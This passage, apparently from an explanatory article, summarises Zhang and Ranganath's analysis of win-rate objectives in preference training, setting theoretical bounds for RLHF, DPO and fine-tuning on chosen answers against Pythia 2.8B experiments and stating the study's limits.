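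Zhang and Ranganath use the measure to sort training methods. Raising an objective that is itself a win rate always raises the win rate, but a lower DPO loss can come with a worse model, for example when probability moves to a response that nobody compared. They also prove that simple fine-tuning on the chosen answers is limited to a win rate against the starting model of one half plus twice the variance of each answer's own win rate, taken across the starting model's answers. In the three-answer example that limit is 54 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$ and 80 per cent for always giving C.

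In practice, the methods ranked in nearly the reverse of the predicted order. The experiments used Pythia 2.8B and two public datasets, with one model as the judge that both labelled the pairs and scored the results. Fine-tuning on chosen answers did about as well as theory predicted, as did DPO with a strong penalty, but RLHF did much worse than predicted. On the dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, RLHF with a learned reward model won between 55 and 70 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, depending on $\beta$. Replacing the reward model with the judge, which removes all error in the reward, lowered this to between 42 and 55 per cent.

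Across all the win-rate variants, the reduction in training loss predicted the final win rate much better than $h$, $\beta$ or the accuracy of the preference estimates did. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that objectives aimed at win rate are better in theory but harder to optimise. The evidence comes from one small model and one PPO implementation, and PPO is sensitive to implementation details. The version with the perfect judge also estimated each win probability from a single opponent's answer, which added noise that standard RLHF avoids by scoring each answer on its own.
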